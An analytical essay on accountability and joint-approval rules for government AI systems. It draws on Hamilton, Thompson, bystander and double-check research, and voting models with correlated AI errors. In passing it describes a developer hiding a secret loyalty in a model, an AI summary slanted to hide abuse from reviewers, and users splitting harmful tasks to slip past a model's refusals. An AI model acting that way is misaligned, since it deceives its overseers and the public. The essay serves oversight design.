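Hamilton distinguished between holding officials responsible through censure, which can cost them their reputation or their post, and through legal punishment. He considered censure more important because officials betray the public's trust far more often than they commit crimes. He argued that sharing power weakens both. The public spreads its anger over several people without knowing who deserves it, and a leader can always claim "I was overruled by my council". In New York, the governor and a council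 shared the power to appoint officials. When scandalous appointments came to light, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed his nominations, and voters could not tell who was right.

Hamilton made an exception for Britain, where nobody could hold the king to account. He thought it wise to give the king a council whose members answered for their advice, even though the king could ignore it. That exception is more relevant to the United States now that former presidents are immune from prosecution for many official acts. A named official who must sign an order, and who lacks that immunity, could serve a similar role.

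### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he rejected the usual answers of blaming the person at the top or the whole group. He wrote in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that a leader who "takes responsibility" usually suffers little for it, and that the gesture often ends the search for anyone else at fault. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each did.

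Thompson would instead ask whether each person helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted under compulsion or in excusable ignorance. Officials often reply that someone else would have done it anyway. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he points out that if this excuses one official, it excuses each of the others too, leaving nobody responsible.

Requiring approval from k of n key-holders can give each approver the excuse that their own approval made no difference. If all three key-holders approve an abusive search under a two-of-three rule, each can truthfully say that the other two approvals were enough. If the rule requires all three, each approval was necessary and no one has that excuse. Spare key-holders save time in a crisis, but they make it easier to deny having made a difference. Thompson answers the excuse by asking whether an approval would have been necessary if the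 others had not already been sufficient. By that test, all three approvers caused the search.

Dividing the work between officials can also leave an important question unasked. Suppose one official confirms that the agency may hold the files, another that the data are accurate, and a third that the system is secure. All three may be right, yet nobody has asked why every name on the list belongs to the opposition. The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish fragmented responsibility, where people are responsible for different features of an outcome, from a responsibility void, where nobody involved is responsible for it. To prevent a void in the records request, the rules should make a particular key-holder responsible for asking about the names.

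Investigators can also leave responsibility unclear. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose to blame general causes, such as a "failure of imagination", rather than individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. Thompson objects that blaming general causes left reformers unsure which offices to redesign. An inquiry into misuse of government AI should establish who typed the request, who approved it and what each had read, even if it recommends no punishment.

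### Whether people do less when others could act

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had participants overhear what seemed to be another participant having an epileptic seizure. Of those who thought they alone could hear it, 85% responded, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too. If five people each had an independent 31% chance of responding, the chance that at least one would respond is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, about the same as for one person who thought no one else could hear.

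Later research found a weaker effect that depends on the situation. *The Bystander-Effect*, a 2011 meta-analysis by Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, combined studies of more than 7,700 people. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, but the effect was smaller in dangerous emergencies. The magazine *The Psychologist* describes an experiment in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those with a companion did. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites security footage from three countries in which someone intervened in nine out of ten violent or aggressive incidents.

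Key-holders would therefore probably speak up if an AI system were visibly about to black out a city. The records request is more worrying, because a list of names on a form does not look like an emergency. The comparison with bystanders is loose, however, because bystanders are strangers with no assigned duty, while key-holders have the job of checking requests.

### Double checks in hospitals

Nurses who check each other's work are a closer parallel. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. The nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse told the second something that might influence the result.

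The required double checks made no clear difference to the error rate. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average. Where the rules left the choice to the nurses, a double check was associated with a statistically significant 29% reduction in the odds of an error. Nurses who ask for a second opinion may pay more attention to it, or they may be more careful people.

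*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from non-independent ones. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices defended using independent checks selectively. Its position is reasonable, since 36 independent checks in one hospital are too few to show whether independence reduces errors.

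A signature does not prove that a check took place. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise, staff completed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check. Similarly, a log with two names beside a search of federal records would show that two people clicked "approve", but not that either read the request.

### The arithmetic of dependent reviewers

If each reviewer misses 10% of errors and they work independently, two reviewers together miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If the second misses half of what the first missed, together they miss 5% (0.1 × 0.5). Real reviewers may do worse. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with a single check and 2.12 with a double check. If nothing else differed, the second nurse caught only about 29% of the errors the first would have let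 through.

Officials who read the same AI-written summary are not independent checks, even if they are honest and don't confer. Suppose the summary omits the one fact that would reveal the abuse in 5% of abusive requests, and each official independently misses about 5% of the rest. One official then misses about 10% of abusive requests. Adding more officials cannot bring that below 5%, because none of them can notice a fact that the summary omits.

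| Number of reviewers | Abuses missed if reviewers are independent | Abuses missed if they share the summary |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 5.2% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Five | 0.001% | 5.0% |

The omissions may also be deliberate. If the official who wants the search also controls the system that summarises the request, the summary could describe a list of opposition politicians as "persons with irregular filings". At least one key-holder should therefore read the original request and the list of names. Summaries from two different models would help less if both tended to leave out the same things.

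### How people review what a machine recommends

Adding a second person to check a machine has sometimes achieved nothing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes two aviation studies in which pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than people working alone. In simulations of a chemical plant, people verified fewer automated decisions when they had a partner. In one of these studies, partners relied on each other so much that the pair together did not check a significantly greater share of the decisions than one person did.

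Expertise gives only partial protection against bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% and 46% correctly.

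People may be deferring to confident advice in general rather than to machines in particular. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed advice from an algorithm no more than the same advice from a human expert. But one AI system can advise every key-holder in every agency, so its mistakes could mislead all of them at once, while a single expert's mistakes rarely would.

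These experiments used older or simulated systems. Today's models make fewer mistakes, which might make human reviewers worse at catching them, because people who search for something rare often miss it when it appears, a well-established finding that Cymek describes. Airports deal with this by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners examine. An agency can't tell how often a key-holder misses abuse by counting signatures, but it could measure this by mixing fake abusive requests with real ones, on a system that would not carry out the fakes. If a key-holder approved 15 of 50 fakes, the agency would learn that this person was missing about 30% of them.

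### When needing many people prevents abuse

The need for many hands has also protected people from their rulers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have, raises the same concern as Forethought's report, that AI could replace the people who might refuse to help someone seize power illegitimately. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one or more of the "many hands" and to refuse to help with such attempts, even if Anthropic makes the request. The document counts surveillance or persecution of political dissidents as an illegitimate use of power. This would cover the records request if the model recognised it as such.

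Involving several officials can weaken a check or strengthen it, depending on whether they repeat one another's work or each do a different part that is needed. Five reviewers who repeat the same work can each leave it to the other four. If an abuse needs an analyst, a lawyer, a prosecutor and a police officer, any of them can obstruct it by refusing, though each may still be tempted to think that someone else will object, particularly if each sees only a small and ordinary part of the plan.

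Copies of one AI model provide far fewer independent checks than the same number of people. In the earlier example, 50 officials who each had a 5% chance of exposing an abusive order had a 92% chance of exposing it together. If a model has a 5% chance of recognising the abuse, and all its copies judge the same facts in the same way, the chance stays at 5% however many copies there are. Real copies vary somewhat in their answers, so the true figure for 50 copies would lie between 5% and 92%.

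An official could also hide the purpose of a request. Anthropic acknowledges that users might split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, and that Claude often has limited context and cannot verify what people tell it. Fifty separate searches for fraud, each naming one politician, might all look legitimate. Anthropic's document covers only its general-access models, and the government can buy models from companies with different rules. A model that refuses is a useful extra safeguard, but a prosecutor cannot examine its motives or punish it for complying.

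### Making each approver answerable

One easy remedy is to have key-holders decide before they see one another's votes. Cymek tested this in two experiments, each with about 60 people who searched simulated breast scans for rare targets. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, pairs found 71% of targets. People working alone found 40%, and Cymek calculated that two independent inspectors would find 65%. When second inspectors could see the marks, they spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors spent 8.9. Those pairs still found 67% of the targets in the final part of the experiment, after the simulated first inspector had stopped marking any.

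Blind voting therefore had no clear advantage when people had only one task. In earlier experiments where participants handled several tasks at once, second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's results made much less effort. Senior officials nearly always have several tasks, so blind voting is probably worth requiring. It adds no delay if everyone receives the request at the same time. However, reviewers may wrongly block more requests because they cannot learn from a colleague that a suspicion is groundless.

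Written reasons make each official's contribution identifiable, which usually makes officials less tempted to leave the work to others. But an official can now have an AI system write a page of them in seconds. A specific question, such as which record gives grounds for suspecting this person, would be harder to answer without reading the file. Each key-holder should answer it separately, since a joint statement would hide who had read the file.

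A record of dissent would have settled the argument in New York, because anyone could have checked who voted for the bad appointments. In today's executive branch, however, a president could use such a record to identify officials to dismiss. An outside body could keep the votes sealed until an investigation, but voters cannot censure officials whose votes they never see. Sealing the votes may be the best available compromise for secret operations, but there is little reason to delay publishing votes on flood payments.

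Naming a lead official gives the public one person to ask about the action, while the other key-holders answer for their own checks. Thompson proposes something similar for whole organisations, with designated overseers who must watch for structural faults and who take the blame if they do nothing. He admits that this adds more people, though with more precise duties. Overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which often conflict because people learn how an office really works by making friends there. Colleagues may also defer to a lead official instead of checking the request.

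Personal liability puts the most pressure on an individual, but only for conduct serious enough to break the law. If five approvers split one fine, each faces a fifth of the penalty, and a fine that would have deterred one official may fail to deter five. Each should therefore face the full penalty, however many officials approved. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether people should be able to sue the government for damages when its AI violates their rights. Such lawsuits could compensate victims even if nobody could tell which official was to blame, but they would put little pressure on the officials.

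### When the official blames the AI

Under sole direction, only one person gives the order, but that person can still blame the system. An official might ask an AI to look for fraud among "high-risk individuals", receive a list of opposition politicians, and say that the system chose the names. The developer who trained the model, the engineers who wrote its standing instructions and the agency that supplied the data may all have influenced the result, so the problem of many hands returns. Even without AI, a single final approver does not guarantee clarity, as shown by the uncertainty over when Noem learned of the lapse at FEMA's helpline.

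Thompson's test for ignorance rules out most such excuses. Under this test, executives are responsible for a subordinate's mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if they did not foresee the exact one. Anyone who gives an AI system a vague order and access to millions of files should expect it to pick some wrong targets, so blaming the AI is no better an excuse than blaming staff. The excuse is much stronger if a developer hid a secret loyalty in the model that competent testers could not find, in which case most of the blame belongs to the developer.

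If a president's AI proxy approves something by predicting what the president wants, investigators may find no order from the president. The law could deal with this by treating the proxy's decisions as the president's own, which would give the president a reason to limit what the proxy may decide.

The opposite mistake is to blame whoever worked most directly with the system. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses its title phrase for people who take the blame for an automated system they had little control over. A duty officer with 20 seconds to accept a recommendation could be blamed this way. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open when a rule requiring a human in the loop secures individual accountability. It is unlikely to do so if the human had neither the time nor the information to refuse. In that case, an inquiry should look at the people who designed the procedure.

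AI could also make blame easier to assign than it was in 1788, when Hamilton doubted that anyone would take the trouble to investigate "the secret springs of the transaction". A complete log would show the exact words of an order, when it was sent and from which account, whereas a spoken remark to an aide leaves no record. But an official who directs the system alone may be able to delete its log, so someone else should keep it, even where that official can act without anyone's approval.

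## Which government AI actions should need joint approval

Keeping an AI system's log with someone outside the chain of command is a small burden, so a government could require it for almost everything the system does. Requiring several people to agree before the system acts can be a much larger burden because it can delay urgent work. Noem's rule added only one signature, and FEMA's rescue teams still waited about three days after the Texas floods. A government therefore has to decide which actions should need joint approval despite the delay.

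### The costs of consent

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this choice in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine someone choosing how many members of a group must agree before it acts, without knowing which decisions will come up or who will win. The more members must agree, the less likely it is that others will push through something that harms this person. If everyone must agree, that risk disappears because the person can refuse. But the time and effort needed to reach agreement rise with the number required, slowly at first and then steeply. The best rule minimises the sum of the expected harm and the effort of reaching agreement.

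The steep rise comes from holdouts like those in the Polish Sejm. If a proposal needs six votes out of ten, its supporters can seek another member's vote when one demands too much, but if it needs all ten, they cannot.

Buchanan and Tullock concede in a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only the time and effort of deciding mattered. This is close to what Hamilton meant by dispatch. But they distinguish dictatorship from a rule that lets any member order the group to act. If anyone in a town could order street repairs at public expense, people would order too many for their own streets, and a single road commissioner would cost taxpayers less. A government AI that obeys any of the thousands of officials with accounts poses a similar problem. Cutting the number of officials who can give it orders may do more good than requiring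 two of them to agree.

Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about a simple majority and expect people to want different rules for different decisions. For most public services, a moderate level of agreement is enough. When a decision could take away someone's rights or property, people would accept a lot of bargaining to get near-unanimous agreement. For example, a town may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours before it lets a landowner depart from the zoning plan.

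They also think people need less protection from laws that treat everyone alike. That suggests requiring fewer signatures for flood payments that follow a published formula than for payments to towns an official has picked. Similarly, a search of every tax return for the same error would need fewer signatures than a search for named people.

The theory fits key-holders imperfectly, because they consent on behalf of others. Three officials from the president's party face little danger from a search of opposition politicians, so their agreement is no evidence that the politicians are safe. At least one key-holder needs to face the same danger or have a duty to those who face it, as a judge does.

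### How many signatures

Buchanan and Tullock studied people who want different things, while *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies people who want the same thing but make mistakes. In its model, each of n committee members judges whether a project is good or bad, and the committee accepts the project if at least k members approve.

In the earlier hypothetical example, each of the three key-holders approves 95% of legitimate requests and 30% of abusive ones. Requiring any two to approve lets through 99.3% of legitimate requests and 21.6% of abusive ones, while requiring all three lets through 85.7% and 2.7%. Which of these two rules is better depends on how harmful it would be to approve an abusive request compared with blocking a legitimate one.

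As in the test for unanswered requests, a is the chance of abuse, H the harm of an abusive action and V the value of a legitimate one. The harm ratio, aH/((1 − a)V), is the harm the public would expect if every request went ahead, divided by the value it would expect. The committee should act on a given set of votes only if the harm ratio is lower than the number of times as likely those votes are for a legitimate request as for an abusive one. An approval is 0.95/0.30, or 3.17, times as likely for a legitimate request, and a refusal is 0.05/0.70, or 0.071, times as likely. Two approvals and one refusal therefore give 3.17² × 0.071, or 0.72, so the committee should act on a 2–1 vote only if the harm ratio is below 0.72. The other limits in the table come from the same calculation.

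| Harm ratio | Best rule with three key-holders, ignoring delay |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0004 | No approval needed |
| 0.0004 to 0.016 | Any one of three |
| 0.016 to 0.72 | Two of three |
| 0.72 to 32 | All three |
| Above 32 | Prohibit the action, even if all three approve |

Sah and Stiglitz prove that a committee should require more approvals when the mix of proposals is worse, and that any scrutiny does more harm than good when nearly all the proposals are good. They also show that the number of required approvals should increase with the size of the committee, but by less than the number of members added.

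That result matters for the records request. Suppose 10% of such requests are abusive, each abusive request does 1,000 units of harm, and each legitimate one is worth 20 units. The harm ratio is then 100/18, or 5.6, so all three key-holders should have to agree. With five key-holders, the best rule is to require four to agree, which passes 97.7% of legitimate requests and 3.1% of abusive ones. Adding two key-holders would cut the share of legitimate requests wrongly blocked from 14.3% to 2.3%, while letting through only slightly more abusive ones.

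Having the reviewers read each request one after another would save some of their time. If all three must approve and each reads only what the previous one has passed, an abusive request takes an average of 1 + 0.3 + 0.09, or 1.39, readings instead of three. A legitimate one still takes 2.85. The saving is therefore small unless abuse is common, and the longer wait rules out this method for urgent requests.

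### Key-holders who rely on AI

The error rates above assume that key-holders judge independently. Suppose instead that the three share one judgement in half of all cases and judge separately in the other half. A two-of-three rule then passes 97.1% of legitimate requests and 25.8% of abusive ones, which is still better than one person deciding alone. The unanimity rule worsens much more, letting through 16.4% of abusive requests, six times as many as when everyone judges separately.

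Officials might try to avoid this by taking advice from different AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models tended to get the same questions wrong. If the average correlation between the errors of n judges is r, the panel carries about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. The correlation was 0.391 on the main set of questions, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges.

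The majority vote of the nine models was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with almost 100% if their errors had been independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar shortfall for a panel of ten models, which was equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes, and finds that the models still shared errors when they differed in developer, prompt or training run. Newer models make fewer mistakes than most of those Kohli tested, but their remaining mistakes are not necessarily independent.

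*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) added correlated errors to Sah and Stiglitz's model and tested it on 174,384 votes by 28 language models. The language models had to accept or reject items such as computer programs and factual claims. Asking one model the same question three times and taking the majority answer barely helped, because it nearly always repeated its mistakes. As the correlation between errors approaches 1, any rule requiring k of n votes behaves like a single judge.

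Setting the number of required approvals by how much harm each kind of error would do, instead of always requiring a majority, reduced losses by about 13%. Also accounting for correlation between reviewers reduced them by only 3 percentage points more. An agency that cannot measure this correlation can therefore still gain a good deal by requiring more approvals where abuse would do more harm. Li and Hai also found that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a split vote if the judges share more errors on bad cases than on good ones, which gives a human key-holder another reason to read the list of names even if every AI adviser approves it.

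### A test for approval beforehand

The number of signatures matters only if approval should come before the action at all. The alternative is to let the system act and review it later. Let d be the share of abuses that prior approval would stop, f the share of legitimate actions it would block, and c the loss from delaying a legitimate action. Approval should come first if

a·H·d > (1 − a)(f·V + c).

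The left side is the harm that approval prevents per request, and the right side is the value it costs.

Suppose approval for the records request stops 80% of abuses, blocks 5% of legitimate searches and causes a delay that does 1 unit of harm. With the same figures as before, approval prevents 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.8, or 80 units of harm, and loses 0.9 × (0.05 × 20 + 1), or 1.8 units, by blocking and delaying legitimate searches, so it should be required before the search.

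For the flood request, suppose that 1% of requests are abusive, an abusive one does 10 units of harm, a legitimate one provides 100 units of benefit, and the delay loses 20 of them. With the same d and f, requiring approval prevents an average of 0.08 units of harm per request but loses 24.75 units of benefit, so officials should send the boats and review the decision later.

These inputs are illustrative, and people would disagree about them. A president's lawyer might say that one records search in 1,000 is abusive, while an opposition leader might say half are. It helps to work out how wrong an estimate can be before the answer changes. With the other inputs fixed, the records request should need approval if more than about one in 400 such requests is abusive. The flood request should go ahead without approval unless about three-quarters of requests like it are abusive. The answer for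 the flood is very secure and the answer for the records less so, but anyone who wants to drop the check on records searches has to argue that they are almost never political.

This test should count only harm that a later review could not put right. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, addressed a similar question about accidents, which a state can discourage by letting victims sue or by setting safety rules beforehand. He identified four considerations: whether the authorities or the people creating the risk know more about it, whether those people could pay for all the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and what each method costs to administer.

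The three requests differ clearly in whether the government could pay for the harm and whether it could escape a lawsuit. The government can compensate a town it wrongly left out of a relief scheme, and the town will notice the omission, but no payment can make up for an election that an opposition party lost after an abusive investigation. A politician who never learns of a search also cannot sue over it. O'Keefe and colleagues add that remedies after the fact are especially hard to win against the federal government. Differences in knowledge can favour later review, since a duty officer watching an intrusion knows more about it than any key-holder on the telephone.

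O'Keefe and colleagues list as an open question when oversight reduces the executive's capacity most, and when it does so less than it first seems to. By this test, oversight reduces capacity most when delay destroys most of an action's value. If the action can wait, c is close to zero, and the check takes little more than the reviewers' time and occasionally blocks an action it should have allowed.

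### Features officials can see in advance

Nobody will estimate H for each request as it arrives, so a usable rule has to depend on features that officials or the system can detect beforehand.

The choice between prior approval and later review depends mostly on whether someone can undo the action. If a later review could reverse 90% of the harm, prior approval adds protection only against the remaining 10%. Reversibility depends on the action's specific consequences. An engineer can reconnect a substation after a shutdown, but no one can revive a hospital patient who died because the shutdown cut power to a ventilator.

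The time available determines c, the loss from delay. For the records request, that loss would have to exceed about 88 units, more than four times the value of a legitimate search, to outweigh the benefit of approval. For the grid request, an hour's delay can eliminate nearly all of the action's value.

Actions against people at home deserve more suspicion than most actions abroad, because an official has most to gain from harming domestic opponents. A search or an arrest can also frighten people who are never targeted themselves.

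One instruction to an AI system can affect millions of people, which raises H, but one approval can cover all of them, which spreads the burden of the delay. When a system makes many similar decisions, joint approval should therefore apply to the rule it follows rather than to each decision.

Finally, some actions affect who holds power or who can hold officials to account. Their harm includes every later abuse they make possible, and fear of punishment deters them least. O'Keefe similarly says congressional approval matters most where a system threatens the constitutional order and later remedies are limited.

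### Eight actions

The table applies these features to eight actions. The suggested controls assume that several people have already approved the system's operating rules.

| Action | Time available | Can someone undo it? | Main danger | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a missile | Seconds or minutes | No | Shooting down the wrong aircraft | One officer or the system acts under fixed rules; investigators review every launch |
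| Defending the grid | Minutes | Usually | A needless blackout | A duty officer acts within a cap; key-holders must approve within hours |
| Flood relief | Hours or days | Money, mostly | Favouritism and fraud | One official acts up to a spending cap; auditors review |
| Decisions on benefits | Days or weeks | Partly | One bad rule harming many people | Joint approval of the rule; notice and a human appeal before a payment stops |
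| Investigating opponents | Weeks | No | Persecution | A judge approves beforehand |
| Using armed force at home | Usually hours or days | No | Deaths, or a seizure of power | Joint approval and rapid court review; a narrow exception to save lives |
| Changing standing instructions | Usually days | The text, but not what the system did under it | Removing the other limits | Joint approval to loosen them; one engineer may tighten them briefly |
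| Switching off logs | Rarely urgent | No | Hiding other abuses | Joint approval, including someone outside the chain of command |

An irreversible action can still be unsuitable for joint approval. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking warplane and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. A second approver would have had only minutes to decide and would probably have seen the same mistaken reports. Better rules about civilian air routes and better evidence for the person deciding could reduce such errors without delaying a ship's response to a real attack.

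In benefit decisions, the rule needs more scrutiny than each case. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, then unlawfully demanded repayment of supposed overpayments from more than 400,000 people. Asking two officials to sign each demand would have been slow, and both would probably have trusted the same calculation. Requiring a lawyer's consent before the scheme began could have stopped it, because government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method needed a change in the law.

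Refunds did not undo all the damage, since some people had gone without necessities or lived for years with a false debt. An agency should therefore take more care before stopping a payment than before starting one, and it should start payments quickly. Paying someone wrongly for a month loses the public a little money, but a person whose payments are wrongly stopped may lose their home before the appeal.

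The use of armed force inside the country is the hardest case, because a real attack may leave no time for joint approval and an invented one could serve as the excuse for a coup. An officer should be able to direct a few armed systems without joint approval, for an hour or two, to protect people from an attack under way. Sending hundreds of them into a city should need joint approval, because it takes time to prepare and officials could seek approval while preparing.

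Changes to standing instructions should be treated differently depending on whether they tighten or loosen a limit. An engineer who discovers that outsiders can trick the system into opening private files should be able to block those files at once. Loosening a limit is seldom so urgent, so it can usually wait for joint approval. But tightening can also be abused, for example to make the system refuse relief to towns that voted for the opposition. An emergency restriction should therefore lapse after a day or so unless the key-holders confirm it.

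The key-holders also need to know that the running system is the version they approved. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model after training, storing it in several safe places and checking regularly that the model still matches it. Key-holders could do the same for the text of the standing instructions.

Logs are worth protecting even when nobody suspects a particular request. Suppose a system receives ten abusive requests a month that could each cause 1,000 units of harm, and the logs let reviewers prevent half of that harm. A month without logs then allows 5,000 more units of harm. Officials who want to protect a secret can seal the log or restrict who reads it, as described earlier, without losing the record. If a disk fails, the system can write to a second site or pause its less urgent work.

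For the last four rows, signatures from officials the president can dismiss would not be enough, so Congress would have to write the limits into law for judges to enforce.

A few categories would probably work better than a separate number of signatures for every kind of request. A longer table could fit more cases exactly, but officials would have more trouble telling which row applied. Buchanan and Tullock note that using one rule for many activities can itself save effort. Sah and Stiglitz suggest that simple organisations may survive because they cope better when circumstances change.

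### When officials relabel an action

The most practical objection is that a president will label an action as whatever kind faces the weakest check. Presidents have already argued that air strikes were not hostilities and that an energy shortage was a national emergency. A president could similarly label a search for opponents' offences as a fraud inquiry, or a deployment of armed drones as disaster relief.

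Relabelling can also distort the estimates behind the rule. Suppose an agency runs 10,000 fraud inquiries a year and five are political, so the chance of abuse across the category is 0.05%. With the figures used for the records request, prior approval would prevent 0.4 units of harm per inquiry and cause about 2, so the category would not seem to need a check. But if only 50 of the inquiries name an elected official or a candidate, and all five political ones are among them, the chance of abuse in that group is 10%, and those 50 should go to a judge.

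The trigger for joint approval should be a fact that software can detect and outsiders can verify, such as whether a search names a candidate, which databases it opens, whether a drone carries a weapon, or how many people an instruction affects. An official's stated purpose should not lower the level of approval required. Someone other than the requester should classify unclear cases and choose the stricter category if the action can wait.

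Officials could still avoid joint approval by searching for everyone who gave money to a certain campaign instead of using a list of names, or by splitting a large operation into small ones. Forethought notes that some misuse is visible only across many sessions, and recommends that reviewers consider patterns of use along with the user's role. Limits could likewise apply to totals, so that ten payments to one contractor in a week would count as a single large payment, and five small groups of drones under one commander would count as one large group.

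These triggers will produce false alarms. For example, a search for records on a plumber who shares a senator's name may be sent to a judge. Reviewing it takes some of the judge's time and delays a search that could usually wait. That harm is modest unless false alarms happen so often that the judge stops reading carefully.

A president who can order engineers to remove the trigger for joint approval can get around any definition of which actions need it, so the standing instructions and the logs need their own protection. If both protections hold, a president who relabels an action has to leave a false description in a record that a court or a later Congress may read.

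### Abuses too rare to estimate

A deeper objection is that the worst abuses are too rare for anyone to estimate their probability. Suppose a system has handled 1,000 sensitive requests without a known abuse. If the requests were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the abuse were a seizure of power that did 1,000,000 units of harm, prior approval could prevent anywhere from zero to 2,400 units of harm per request.

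With the values assumed for the records request, it would take about 1.2 million requests without an abuse to show that approval was not worthwhile. Even then, a clean record under one president would be weak evidence about the next. The size of H is just as uncertain, because people disagree about how many unsolved ordinary crimes would be as bad as the loss of free elections.

Vermeule (2015), in *Optimal Abuse of Power*, quotes the political theorist Jon Elster, who doubts that designers of institutions can determine such trade-offs, because they would need to know both what counts as a good outcome and how a given rule would produce it. Vermeule replies that people can often tell whether a change would be an improvement without knowing the ideal arrangement. They can keep making improvements until they see no further gain, but they may miss a better system that is very different from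 the present one.

Trial and error works well for flood payments, because an agency can raise the spending cap, see how much fraud follows and lower it again. It is a bad way to set limits on armed force or the control of logs, because one mistake could remove the people who would have corrected it.

Vermeule would still object to strict prevention. He argues that a government should accept some abuse of power in return for other benefits, because one that never abused its power would do "too little, do it too amateurishly, and do it too slowly". Monitors cost money and can abuse their own powers, so they need monitors too. Having them all watch one another creates delay and conflict. Officials also protect people from abuses by private companies.

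Formal theory gives him some support. *Endogenous Political Institutions* (Aghion, Alesina and Trebbi, 2004) treats the size of the minority that can block a law as a society's central constitutional choice. An unrestrained leader may become a tyrant, but too many checks block action too often. Vermeule draws on this paper to argue that looser constraints become more valuable as the world changes faster. AI strengthens his argument because it now lets criminals and foreign governments attack before a committee can meet.

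But AI also lets an official do more harm, since it can replace the staff who might have refused to help. Faster change makes it more harmful to delay a response to an attack on the grid, but it adds much less to the harm of waiting a week to search a politician's tax records. Vermeule's argument is therefore a good reason not to require joint approval for every action, but it only weakly supports dropping the requirement for actions that can wait.

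Nobody has to settle the probability of a disaster to justify requiring joint approval for those actions. In the records example, approval reduces the value of each legitimate search by 2 units, or a tenth. A public that fears persecution can reasonably accept that loss as insurance, much as people insure a house without knowing the exact chance of a fire.

Waiting for joint approval can do much more harm when an action is both urgent and potentially catastrophic, such as turning a large force of armed robots on an apparent uprising in the capital. Many people could die if the robots wait, but also if they obey a president who invented the uprising. The formula cannot resolve this, because nobody has credible values to put into it. A government can reduce the stakes beforehand by limiting how much armed AI one person can direct, as Forethought proposes. The limit would still leave some force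 available in the first hour, and it would reduce the damage from an abusive order, however likely such an order is.
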